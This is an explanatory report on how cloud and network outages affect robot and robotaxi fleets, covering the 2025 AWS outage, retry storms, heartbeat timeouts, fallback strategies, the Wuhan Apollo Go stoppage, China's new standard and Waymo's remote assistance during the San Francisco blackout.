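| 2:20 pm | The last affected services in Amazon's main timeline have recovered |

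Recovery took a long time because of leases, the short-term registrations that AWS's management software renews with each physical server every few minutes. Renewal needs DynamoDB, so leases expired one after another during the night. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but the software could not place new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After almost two hours, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied the queues.

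The software that distributes network settings also fell behind, so new virtual machines started without them. These machines failed automatic health checks and were removed from service, then put back when the next check succeeded. The extra checks overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole zones and took working capacity out of service. Engineers disabled the automatic switching at 9:36 am.

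A fleet that kept copies of its database tables in another region could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late. But for an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't use one common type of login in any region, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia.

### Which robots and devices stopped

Most of the documented effects on physical devices were in homes. Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* describes Eight Sleep mattress covers that got stuck heating or in an odd position. Their buttons also needed the internet. Two days later, the company introduced a Bluetooth backup mode. Users of Amazon's Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers also reported failures, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

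There is little reporting on how Amazon's cloud outage affected robots. This Week in Security's *Amazon's cloud outage takes much of the internet down with it* (2025) mentions in passing that Roomba vacuum cleaners could not connect. Tom's Guide reported that Litter-Robot, a self-cleaning litter box, stopped cleaning, but its maker said that the machine worked normally and only the app was delayed. GeekWire quotes an Amazon warehouse worker who spent ten hours waiting for the system to come back, but does not mention whether the robots there stopped.

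Earlier AWS outages show more clearly what happens when a management service is lost. During one in December 2021, delivery drivers who already had their routes switched their phones to airplane mode and kept working, while vans without routes stood idle (Soper, 2021, *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc*). Robots with stored jobs would likewise keep working, while those without would stop. Scanners in Amazon's warehouses also stopped working that day, according to Data Center Dynamics. Gizmodo reported that in another AWS-related outage, a Roomba owner could no longer stop the robot. Losing the stop command is worse than losing the start command, but a button on the robot can stop it without a network.

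During an outage, devices that are already connected may do better than those that have to make a new connection. Network Optix (2025), a video software company, reported in its 20 October incident notice that existing connections continued, apart from some random dropouts, while new systems could not connect. An owner who restarts a robot during an outage, hoping to fix it, can therefore break a connection that still worked.

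### Retry storms

Most software resends a request if it gets no answer. This is sensible when one message has gone missing, but it can keep a whole service down.

If 1,000 robots each send two requests a second, servers that can answer 3,000 a second normally have capacity to spare. But if the service fails and every robot repeats each failed request three times, the load rises from 2,000 requests a second to 8,000. This overload can continue after the original fault is gone, because the servers still can't answer most of the requests in time and the robots keep repeating them. Engineers call this a retry storm.

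On 7 December 2021, an automated increase in the capacity of one AWS service caused a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices between two AWS networks. AWS (2021) reported that retries then kept those devices congested. Software in the clients should have slowed the retries, but a hidden fault stopped it from working properly. The congestion also cut off the monitoring data that engineers needed to find its source, and the devices took almost seven hours to recover fully. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an older disruption in which engineers could add capacity only after reducing the retries.

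The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, which makes each client wait longer after every failure and adds randomness. After the $k$-th failure, a robot waits for a random time between zero and

$$\min(W,\; b\,2^k)$$

With $b$ = 1 second and a maximum $W$ of 60 seconds, the upper limit is 2 seconds after the first failure, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 60. The doubling reduces the load during a long outage. Without the randomness, 1,000 robots that lost their connection at the same moment would also try to reconnect at the same moments.

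After a ten-minute outage, all the robots would have reached the 60-second limit. About 33 would reconnect in the first second and the last within a minute, after an average wait of 20 seconds. Some robots would therefore stand idle for up to a minute after the service recovers. An operator might set a shorter limit for robots that could be blocking a road, and a longer one for uploads of old recordings.

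Every client has to use randomised backoff, as Pluralsight's *What happened with the AWS outage?* stresses. Google's Service Control system lacked it in June 2025, according to Google's explanation, which Ventrata reproduces. When parts of the system restarted, they all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, and one of Google's larger regions took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Because one badly written client can cause such a surge, the service also needs to limit how many requests it accepts, as AWS's engineers did by hand in October 2025.

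### Whether large clouds are still the safer choice

Defenders of the cloud can reply that a warehouse's own server would fail more often. Few warehouses can match a large provider's spare hardware, backup power and overnight engineers. Gergely notes that AWS promises 99.99% availability for DynamoDB when it runs across several zones, and has a record of keeping that promise. The October outage alone lasted more than three times as long as 99.99% availability allows in a year, but many local servers would do no better.

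Suppose 1,000 robots work in 20 warehouses, 50 in each. They can all use one cloud service that is down 0.1% of the time, or each warehouse can have its own server that is down 0.5% of the time, independently of the others.

| | One cloud service | 20 local servers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots down | 1 | 5 |
| Time with all 1,000 down | About 9 hours a year | Practically none |
| Average of the squared number down | 1,000 | 274 |

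If damage is proportional to the number of stopped robots, the cloud is five times better. This is roughly true of lost output in warehouses that don't depend on each other. If damage grows with the square of that number, so that twice as many stopped robots do four times the harm, the local servers are more than three times better. Robotaxis in one city may be closer to this second case, because stopped cars block one another and all need the same remote staff.

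The local servers may also be less independent than the table assumes, since a company would probably buy 20 of the same model and install the same software on all of them. An operator can combine the two options by normally using the cloud and switching to a simpler local server when the cloud fails. With the same figures, both would be down at the same time for less than three minutes a year if their failures were independent. Their failures would not be independent if, for example, the local server had to check its password with the cloud before it could take over.

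## What robots do when the connection is lost

A robot can detect a lost connection only when expected messages fail to arrive. It then has to react using whatever model, map and orders it has on board. The robots in a fleet usually run the same software, so an outage that reaches all of them triggers the same reaction in each one.

### Missed heartbeats

Most systems detect a lost connection with heartbeats, which are small messages the service sends at a fixed interval, such as ten times a second. Each heartbeat resets a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot's software treats the connection as lost. The service keeps a similar timer for each robot because a link can fail in only one direction, in which case a robot may still receive orders while its reports go missing.

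A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If a network gateway sends the heartbeats, they keep coming after the program that assigns tasks has crashed. It is safer if the program the robot depends on sends them. Each heartbeat also needs a timestamp, because one that spent eight seconds in a queue doesn't show that the link works now.

A short timeout causes false alarms, and a long one delays the reaction. Suppose the network loses each message independently with probability $p$, and the robot raises an alarm after $k$ missed messages in a row. With $n$ messages a day, the number of false alarms per day is about

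$$n\,(1-p)\,p^k$$

Ten heartbeats a second make 864,000 a day. If the network loses 1% of them, the choice looks like this:

| Missed messages before the alarm | Longest time to notice | Distance at 50 km/h | False alarms, one robot | False alarms, 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 seconds | 3 metres | 86 a day | 86,000 a day |
| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 4 metres | 0.9 a day | 860 a day |
| 5 | 0.5 seconds | 7 metres | One in 32 years | One in 12 days |

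Wireless networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so waiting for five missed messages may not be enough to prevent false alarms. A car that drives under a bridge or switches between phone masts may receive nothing for two seconds. If that happens 20 times a day, any timeout well below two seconds gives about 20 false alarms per car per day, even if the formula predicts fewer. A five-second timeout would avoid them, but a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time.

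How long a robot can wait depends on what it needs the connection for. An arm controlled from a data centre can wait about a second, whereas a five-second gap is harmless to a robotaxi unless it needs remote help at that moment. Engineers can also design a robot to respond in stages. A car might slow slightly after two seconds, start looking for a place to stop after 30, and stop after a minute, so a false alarm at the first stage would cause only a small delay.

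A service that pauses for six seconds sets off every five-second timer in the fleet at nearly the same moment. The fleet loses less than a minute if the robots resume on their own when the heartbeats return, but staff can be busy for hours if a person has to release each robot. With automatic release, a robot with a weak signal may stop and start repeatedly. The software can prevent this by waiting until the link has been steady for a while.

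### Six possible responses

| Response | What has to work on board | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Everything the job requires | Nobody can correct the robot or call it back |
| Finish the task, then wait | Stored orders and a place to wait | The orders may be out of date |
| Slow down | Speed control | A slow robot gets in the way and still needs a next step |
| Pull over | Sensors, steering and a way to find free space | There may be no free space nearby |
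| Return to base | Positioning, a stored route and enough energy | Many robots may arrive together |
| Stop at once | Brakes | The robot may stop in a dangerous place |

Stopping at once needs the fewest working parts, so it makes sense as a last resort. A car that has lost its cameras may have no better option. But if a car drives with its own computers and has lost only its network, everything in the middle column still works, and software that treats the two faults alike needlessly rules out most of the car's options.

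For automated vehicles, most of these responses are meant to end in a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state a vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. "Minimal" is relative to the available options. A parking bay is safer than a hard shoulder, and a hard shoulder is safer than a traffic lane, but a vehicle that cannot reach a bay or a shoulder may have to stop in the lane. AVSC (2023), an industry group's guidance on remote assistance, describes how a driverless vehicle in a situation beyond its design can then ask a remote person for suggestions. If the connection itself has failed, that request may never arrive, and the vehicle stays where it is until someone reaches it in person.

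The main argument for stopping is that nobody can supervise a robot that is out of contact. The operator cannot order it to halt, and its passengers may be unable to call for help. The argument for continuing is that most trips don't require help. Suppose robotaxis need remote help once every 100 kilometres on average, and 100 of them lose contact with three kilometres left to drive. If they all finish their trips, about three get stuck. If they all pull over within 300 metres, the expected number stuck is 0.3. If they all stop immediately, 100 cars are left standing in the road.

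These figures are invented, and the better choice can change with conditions. During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis needed help much more often than usual, which made a long trip without contact riskier. Pulling over soon is a reasonable compromise for a car in either case. A warehouse robot might instead finish carrying its shelf and wait outside the aisles.

### Why stopping is not always safe

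Traffic on an urban expressway may approach a stopped car at 80 km/h. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop. A driver coming around a bend or following a lorry may not see the stopped car in time. A passenger who gets out has to cross the same traffic.

A drone with rotors cannot switch off in mid-air. From a height of 50 metres, it would hit the ground at about 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. It can hover, but hovering drains the battery. A drone four kilometres from base that flies at 10 metres a second needs 6 minutes and 40 seconds to get home in still air. If it has ten minutes of power left, it can wait a little over three minutes for the connection to return. Against a headwind of 5 metres a second, the flight takes more than 13 minutes, so the drone has to land somewhere else. A fixed-wing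 drone cannot hover, so it has to circle. If someone is jamming the radio link, satellite positioning may fail as well, and a drone that navigates by it cannot find its way back.

A boat that stops its engine drifts. A one-knot current carries it 1.85 kilometres in an hour, perhaps into a shipping lane or onto rocks, and an anchor helps only in shallow water. Holding position takes engine power and satellite positioning but no data connection, so a boat can do it on its own if its software has that function.

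A walking humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if the motors lose power. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the ankles and the ankle motors apply no force, a one-degree lean grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Locking the joints in the middle of a step can also make the robot fall, because its weight may lie outside its one supporting foot. A humanoid should therefore finish the step, bring both feet to the ground, put down its load and crouch or sit before it switches off, and the software that controls this has to run on board.

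The same problem affects the emergency stop. Many industrial machines have one that cuts power immediately, which is sensible for a conveyor belt, but a humanoid needs a controlled stop that keeps its motors running until it is in a stable position.

### Navy boats without Starlink

In August 2025, a worldwide outage of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network interrupted a US Navy test off the California coast. The outage left two dozen unmanned boats bobbing in the water and halted operations for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), which cites internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

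Jeans does not describe how the Navy had set the boats to react. They may have been programmed to stop when they lost the connection, which would be a fallback that worked as designed, though perhaps a poor one for wartime. Or they may have stopped because they had no further instructions, which would mean that nobody had prepared a fallback. The Pentagon's chief information officer told Reuters that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network, but any other links the boats had did not keep the test going.

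The Navy had already had trouble with Starlink when the network was working. During tests in April 2025 with unmanned boats and flying drones, the Starlink connection was unreliable because controlling several vehicles used so much data. The Navy's safety report found that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Intermittent connection losses disrupted another series of tests in the weeks before the August outage, and the causes of those losses were unclear.

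A robot can react to an overloaded link as if it were broken. A 100-byte heartbeat sent ten times a second uses 8 kilobits a second, while a video stream of 4 megabits a second uses 500 times as much. If both share one queue, the heartbeats wait behind the video, and the timers run out even though the network is still carrying data. Operators can give priority to heartbeats and stop commands, and reduce video quality when many vehicles are active. They can also test with the full fleet, since a trial with two boats would not reveal the problem.

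Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that Starlink's low price and wide availability outweigh the risk of an outage. He may be right about the choice of network, but the boats still need a plan for an outage, and a stored patrol route or meeting point would take little effort to add.

### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan, a city in central China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. EVMagz reported that some had stopped on elevated highways.

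Nobody has published an exact count, and the police statement mentioned numerous cars without giving a figure. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more in a video by the Chinese news outlet The Paper, cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A July column, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives about 80 to 100 without a source. The officer's figure is better, but it is still an estimate from the first hours.

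According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's page, Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024. If that is correct, at most about a tenth of the fleet blocked the roads. The rest may also have been affected without being reported, because nobody would have called the police about a parked or charging car.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy traffic beside the car. The trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan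 vouchers.

Other passengers did get through to staff. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), a reprint of a Consumer Daily article, reports the account of a rider whose car stopped just after a turn. The screen reported a fault in the driving system and promised staff within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the rider pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an employee, who also blamed the network and said it was all right to get out. The July column therefore goes too far when it says that the SOS buttons and screen phones provided no effective help. They worked for only some passengers, as one would expect of a call centre that received many calls at once.

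Police reported no injuries. Wang mentions online videos of rear-ended cars, and 数智研究社 also reports several rear-end collisions, but neither gives a number.

Apollo Go had earlier problems in the city. According to FintecDaily, several of its cars stalled and caused a traffic jam in July 2024, and a map fault led to a suspension the following month.

### What is known about the cause

The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. This preliminary finding does not mention a lost cloud connection, and it could cover a network fault, a crashed management service or a defect in the cars' own software.

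The explanation that the cars lost their connection comes from other sources. Apollo Go's customer service staff spoke of network abnormalities. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and the backend was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected that a problem with either cloud communication or the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". By July, 数智研究社 was presenting the lost connection as the established cause, but cited no new evidence.

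Zhu's argument shows that separate faults in 100 cars are very unlikely. It is weaker against a software defect, because cars with the same software can fail at the same time, for example after receiving the same faulty data. Lu, one of the passengers, said his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. If so, its motor, steering and at least some of its driving software still worked, and it had probably been waiting for permission or instructions. This fits a lost connection, but it also fits a software fault that kept the car stopped until staff released it.

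On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told the press that the authorities had begun investigating the cause and would publish the result. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that neither the cause nor details of any fixes had been published. The lost cloud connection remains a plausible hypothesis.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, it explains why the cars lost contact but not why they stopped where they did. An outage can stop a car in a traffic lane only if the software's fallback allows it. Zhu said the cars should ideally have been able to pull over to the roadside.

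### Suspension and partial return

Early reports conflict on whether service continued. Customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April it also confirmed that service was suspended across the city. TechNode described a citywide suspension with a gradual return. In fact, the cars were out of service for about four months. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that in June Apollo Go's app still listed Wuhan as an open city but had no cars available for anyone who ordered a ride. Residents found rows of the cars under covers in car parks.

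The suspension also spread to cities where no mass stoppage had occurred. By late June, service had resumed in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen but not in Nanjing or Hefei. The returning cars carried new safety cards that showed passengers where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer, both of which work without a network.

In August, Wuhan residents could order rides again in some outer districts, but not in the city centre, where traffic is heavier. FintecDaily reports that riders completed trips in the economic development zone but waited a long time in Caidian without getting a car. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its terms of use to list network faults, communication failures, hacking and power cuts among the known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride.

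Miller (2026) reports in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article on an investment website, that China also stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving nationwide on 29 April, which blocked fleet expansions and new pilot programmes. The date is unconfirmed, but San Vicente (2026) supports the broader account in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reporting on 23 July that robotaxis were authorised again after a suspension of several months.

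### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system handles everything within the conditions it was designed for, as in a robotaxi. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Work on the new standard began before the Wuhan stoppage. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* says public comment on an earlier draft closed on 13 April.

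The draft submitted for approval on 16 June addressed the Wuhan problem. As 王 paraphrases it, a car may use remote assistance but must not depend on it for driving. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car has to respond reasonably using its own systems, such as by making a safe stop in a minimal risk condition. It also must not exit automated driving while moving, except into a few safe preset states.

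TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. It probably keeps these rules, since the approval draft is the last stage before publication. In Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026), Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained the final standard's aim for a car that cannot continue. A Level 3 car should stop at the side of the road without obstructing traffic. A Level 4 car has to meet the higher requirement of reaching a safe area, also without obstructing traffic. A robotaxi that stands in a lane of the Third Ring Road for an hour does not meet either requirement.

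Proving a violation may be harder. Sidley's lawyers, working from an AI-generated translation, found that the earlier draft used many undefined words, such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", and was much less detailed for Level 4 than for Level 3. A manufacturer could argue that stopping in the lane was reasonable because the car found no free space.

Much will therefore depend on the safety documents that manufacturers must submit before they launch a model. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that these must identify the system's risks and explain how the manufacturer reduces them, and that a 17-page appendix sets out the required contents. Regulators could use the documents to ask what happens when every car in a city loses contact. A track test can show that one car pulls over when engineers cut its connection, but not whether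 a ring road has room for a hundred cars to do the same.

The rules will also take time to reach existing cars. The June draft gave already approved models another 13 months to comply, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026). If the final standard kept that period, those models have until about August 2028.

Some cities have already set their own requirements. Shanghai's February 2023 test scheme for cars without a safety driver, *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案*, included requirements for detecting failures and responding safely. The city's newer rules took effect on 30 October 2026. They require a minimal-risk response from driverless test and demonstration vehicles, and the operator must send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide its compiler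 developed with language models. One crew on call is enough for a single breakdown, but if a hundred cars stop at the same time, the operator needs close to a hundred crews, because few crews could deal with one car and set out for the next within 15 minutes.

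## Remote human assistance when many robots ask at once

A small pool of remote assistants is enough only while robotaxis need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left many of Waymo's cars facing dark traffic lights on the same afternoon, and some waited a long time for an assistant to respond.

### What a remote assistant sees and decides

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the assistant's screen, which shows live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car's software has detected. The assistant can rewind the video. The car and the assistant communicate mostly through questions and answers. At a construction site with oddly placed cones, for example, the car may send a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant can also mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.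 The car's software checks each suggestion against the current surroundings and may delay or reject it, for instance because a cyclist is about to cross the proposed path.

Remote driving is a different job. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, according to the definition in the industry standard SAE J3016, quoted by Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

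Companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff can only give advice. Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February 2026 that it had never used it outside training.

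A remote driver needs a fast connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An assistant who only has to say which lane is closed can tolerate a longer delay, because the answer is unlikely to change in a quarter of a second. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. For a car at a junction, the wait for a free assistant can matter far more than these delays.

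The two jobs also need very different numbers of staff. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) describes a simulation in which 125 remote drivers replaced 250 truck drivers, or one remote driver for every two trucks. Even this saving depends on remote drivers switching trucks between trips. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

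### Why a small team is usually enough

Waymo's remote assistants work from a common pool rather than watching particular cars. Each one answers a request, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. The company says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant replies. It sets staffing from records of how often cars ask for help in each city and at each time of day, which works as long as demand follows past patterns.

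Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, calculates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough for every vehicle in the United States if all of them drove themselves, each needed help once every 397 hours and each request occupied an operator for five minutes. About 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment, or roughly 600 for each operator. But if all 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston needed a remote driver at once, the country's operators could serve only a fraction of them.

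Goodall's estimate uses the Erlang C formula, with which call centres calculate the chance that a caller has to wait. Suppose $c$ assistants are on duty and the incoming requests are enough to keep $A$ of them busy on average. The chance of waiting is

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{A^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{A^k}{k!} + \dfrac{A^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-A}}$$

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another, and it works only while $A$ is smaller than $c$. For 70 assistants who take 30 seconds per answer on average, it gives these results:

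| Requests an hour | Assistants busy on average | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 35 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 7,200 | 60 | 15% | 0.4 seconds |
| 7,800 | 65 | 44% | 2.6 seconds |
| More than 8,400 | All 70 | Almost certain | Keeps growing during the surge |

A manager who watches only waiting times would get little warning before a large pool of operators is overloaded. Requests can rise from 4,200 to 7,800 an hour while the average wait stays below three seconds, but a further 8% rise uses up the remaining capacity.

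Requests that arrive together cause delays even when the hourly total is small. Ten assistants who spend 30 seconds on each request can easily handle 70 scattered over an hour. If all 70 arrive at the same moment, the last group gets its answers after three and a half minutes. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models such batches. In the model, a car that needs help sends several possible future scenes to different people, so each call for help creates many jobs. The study found that remote support still needed far fewer people than a safety driver in every car, but batches strongly affected how many. However, the modeled batches come from separate cars at random times, whereas a single blackout can make a whole district's cars request help at once.

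### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The blackout acted as a common-cause failure by giving many of Waymo's cars the same difficulty, though their own hardware was not the problem. Waymo (2026) reported in a 30 January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area for some time between noon and 11 p.m.

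Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going, and waits for the answer. Signals had started failing by noon, but Waymo says its cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

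In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following days, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The filing also reports 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in the affected area, a figure Waymo had at first treated as confidential. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, such as from a remote assistant. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers retrieved it manually. A car that drove on by itself may have done so only after getting an answer from a remote assistant.

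Waymo cautions that not all of these stops came from dark signals. Some may have resulted from congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary traffic, such as a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The company also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was needed. If Waymo's count is complete, slow answers at dark junctions therefore caused at most 1,593 long stops. All 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes each, which adds up to at least 53 hours of standing time. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing does not give their durations.

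San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a 2 March hearing at City Hall. The filing counts stops, and a car could stop more than once. At most 829 cars stopped. SFCTA's other figures fit the filing better. It reports at least 63 manual retrievals, and 63 is just under 4% of the filing's 1,593 stops.

### Emergency services in a second queue

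At the same hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, testified that her department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One employee was on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said state law allows 30 seconds. The mayor got through faster by contacting Waymo's executives himself.

Carroll said that city workers had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, and that this could delay help for people in danger. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

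Carroll said the city had problems with the cars almost immediately, whereas Waymo said the surge in requests came at about 5 p.m. Both accounts could be right if cars got stuck in traffic before the assistants were overloaded. In that case, faster answers would have prevented only part of the disruption.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge had delayed both its answers to hotline calls and its help for the cars. The hotline was therefore slow when the city needed it to report cars already waiting for help. The same arrangement can work well when only one car is stuck. After a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer reached Waymo, got into a car that was in the way and drove it into a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the whole episode took less than three minutes.

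### How long a limited fleet has to wait

The Erlang C formula assumes an endless supply of new requests. In a real fleet, a car waiting for help at one junction cannot reach the next and make another request, so the queue cannot grow forever. A simple calculation gives the shortest average wait such a fleet can expect.

Each car drives for an average time $Z$ before it needs help, waits for a time $W$, and then occupies an assistant for a time $S$. It therefore sends one request every $Z + W + S$ minutes, and $N$ cars together send $N/(Z+W+S)$ requests a minute. An assistant can answer $\mu = 1/S$ requests a minute, so $c$ assistants can answer at most $c\mu$. Over a long period, the cars cannot receive more answers than that:

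$$\frac{N}{Z+W+S} \le c\mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad W \ge \frac{N}{c\mu} - Z - S$$

If the right-hand side is negative, there are enough assistants and the formula gives no wait, although random clusters of requests can still cause short waits. For example, with the 829 cars from the filing, the 70 assistants that Waymo later reported and an assumed 30 seconds per answer, the first term is 829 × 0.5 / 70 = 5.9 minutes.

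| Average driving time between requests | Shortest possible average wait | Cars waiting or being helped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | About 40 |
| 5 minutes | 0.4 minutes | At least 129 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | At least 409 |
| 2 minutes | 3.4 minutes | At least 549 |

Waits become unavoidable once each car requests help more often than every 5.4 minutes. If each car makes one request for every two minutes of driving, about two-thirds of the fleet is stopped at any moment, even though each answer takes only half a minute.

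These figures do not reconstruct the blackout, because the 829 cars were not all active at once and the 70 assistants also served other cities. Counting every car lengthens the calculated waits, while counting every assistant shortens them. With 400 active cars and 35 available assistants, for instance, the shortest average wait in the last row would be 3.2 minutes instead of 3.4. The time between requests is also invented. Outsiders have little to base it on, since all seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their assistants help.

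The overload was probably less severe than in the last row, or it affected fewer cars. In that row, assistants answer 8,400 requests an hour, after stops that average almost four minutes, whereas Waymo reported about 7,000 crossings of dark signals for the whole day, and 1,593 long stops.

The time per answer matters as much as the number of assistants. If an assistant needs a minute instead of 30 seconds to judge a chaotic junction, the first term doubles to 11.8 minutes. Even cars that ask only once every ten minutes then wait 0.8 minutes on average.

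The calculation also assumes that every answered car can leave. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A car at the back of such a line may get permission to go but remain stuck and have to ask again, which wastes the first answer. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier case in the city's North Beach neighbourhood, where about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not whether poor sorting made it worse.

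### Earlier alerts, fewer requests and more staff

Waymo has introduced an internal alert that responds to a sudden increase in requests about dark traffic signals. Counting requests gives managers an earlier warning than tracking waiting times, which rise late, so they have time to act. On the day of the blackout, service was suspended 55 minutes after the surge in requests, and the first signals had failed about five hours before the surge. An alert linked to the signal failures could have come even earlier.

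Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out. Cars that receive this information can better account for a dark signal, so they request help less often, which increases $Z$. If the marking raised the driving time between requests in the illustration from two minutes to ten, the backlog of about 480 waiting cars would clear in roughly six minutes without additional staff. The filing does not report how many requests the marking removes in practice. The marking also requires a working connection and an accurate boundary. If a region is marked wrongly, every car in it could make the same mistake about a signal that is dark for another reason.

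Adding staff is more expensive. The example fleet would need at least 166 assistants to avoid a forced wait when cars ask for help every two minutes, compared with 40 when they ask every ten. Most of the extra assistants would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff and to be able to add many more people in an emergency. Those people would have to be trained in advance, because Waymo certifies assistants separately for each type of request.

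A larger company can absorb a local surge more easily. If Waymo kept one assistant for every 43 cars, a fleet of 20,000 would have about 465 assistants. The same 829 cars in one blacked-out city would no longer overload them, even if each car asked for help every two minutes. This advantage shrinks if the number of cars in that city grows as fast as the whole fleet, or if a storm affects several cities at once.

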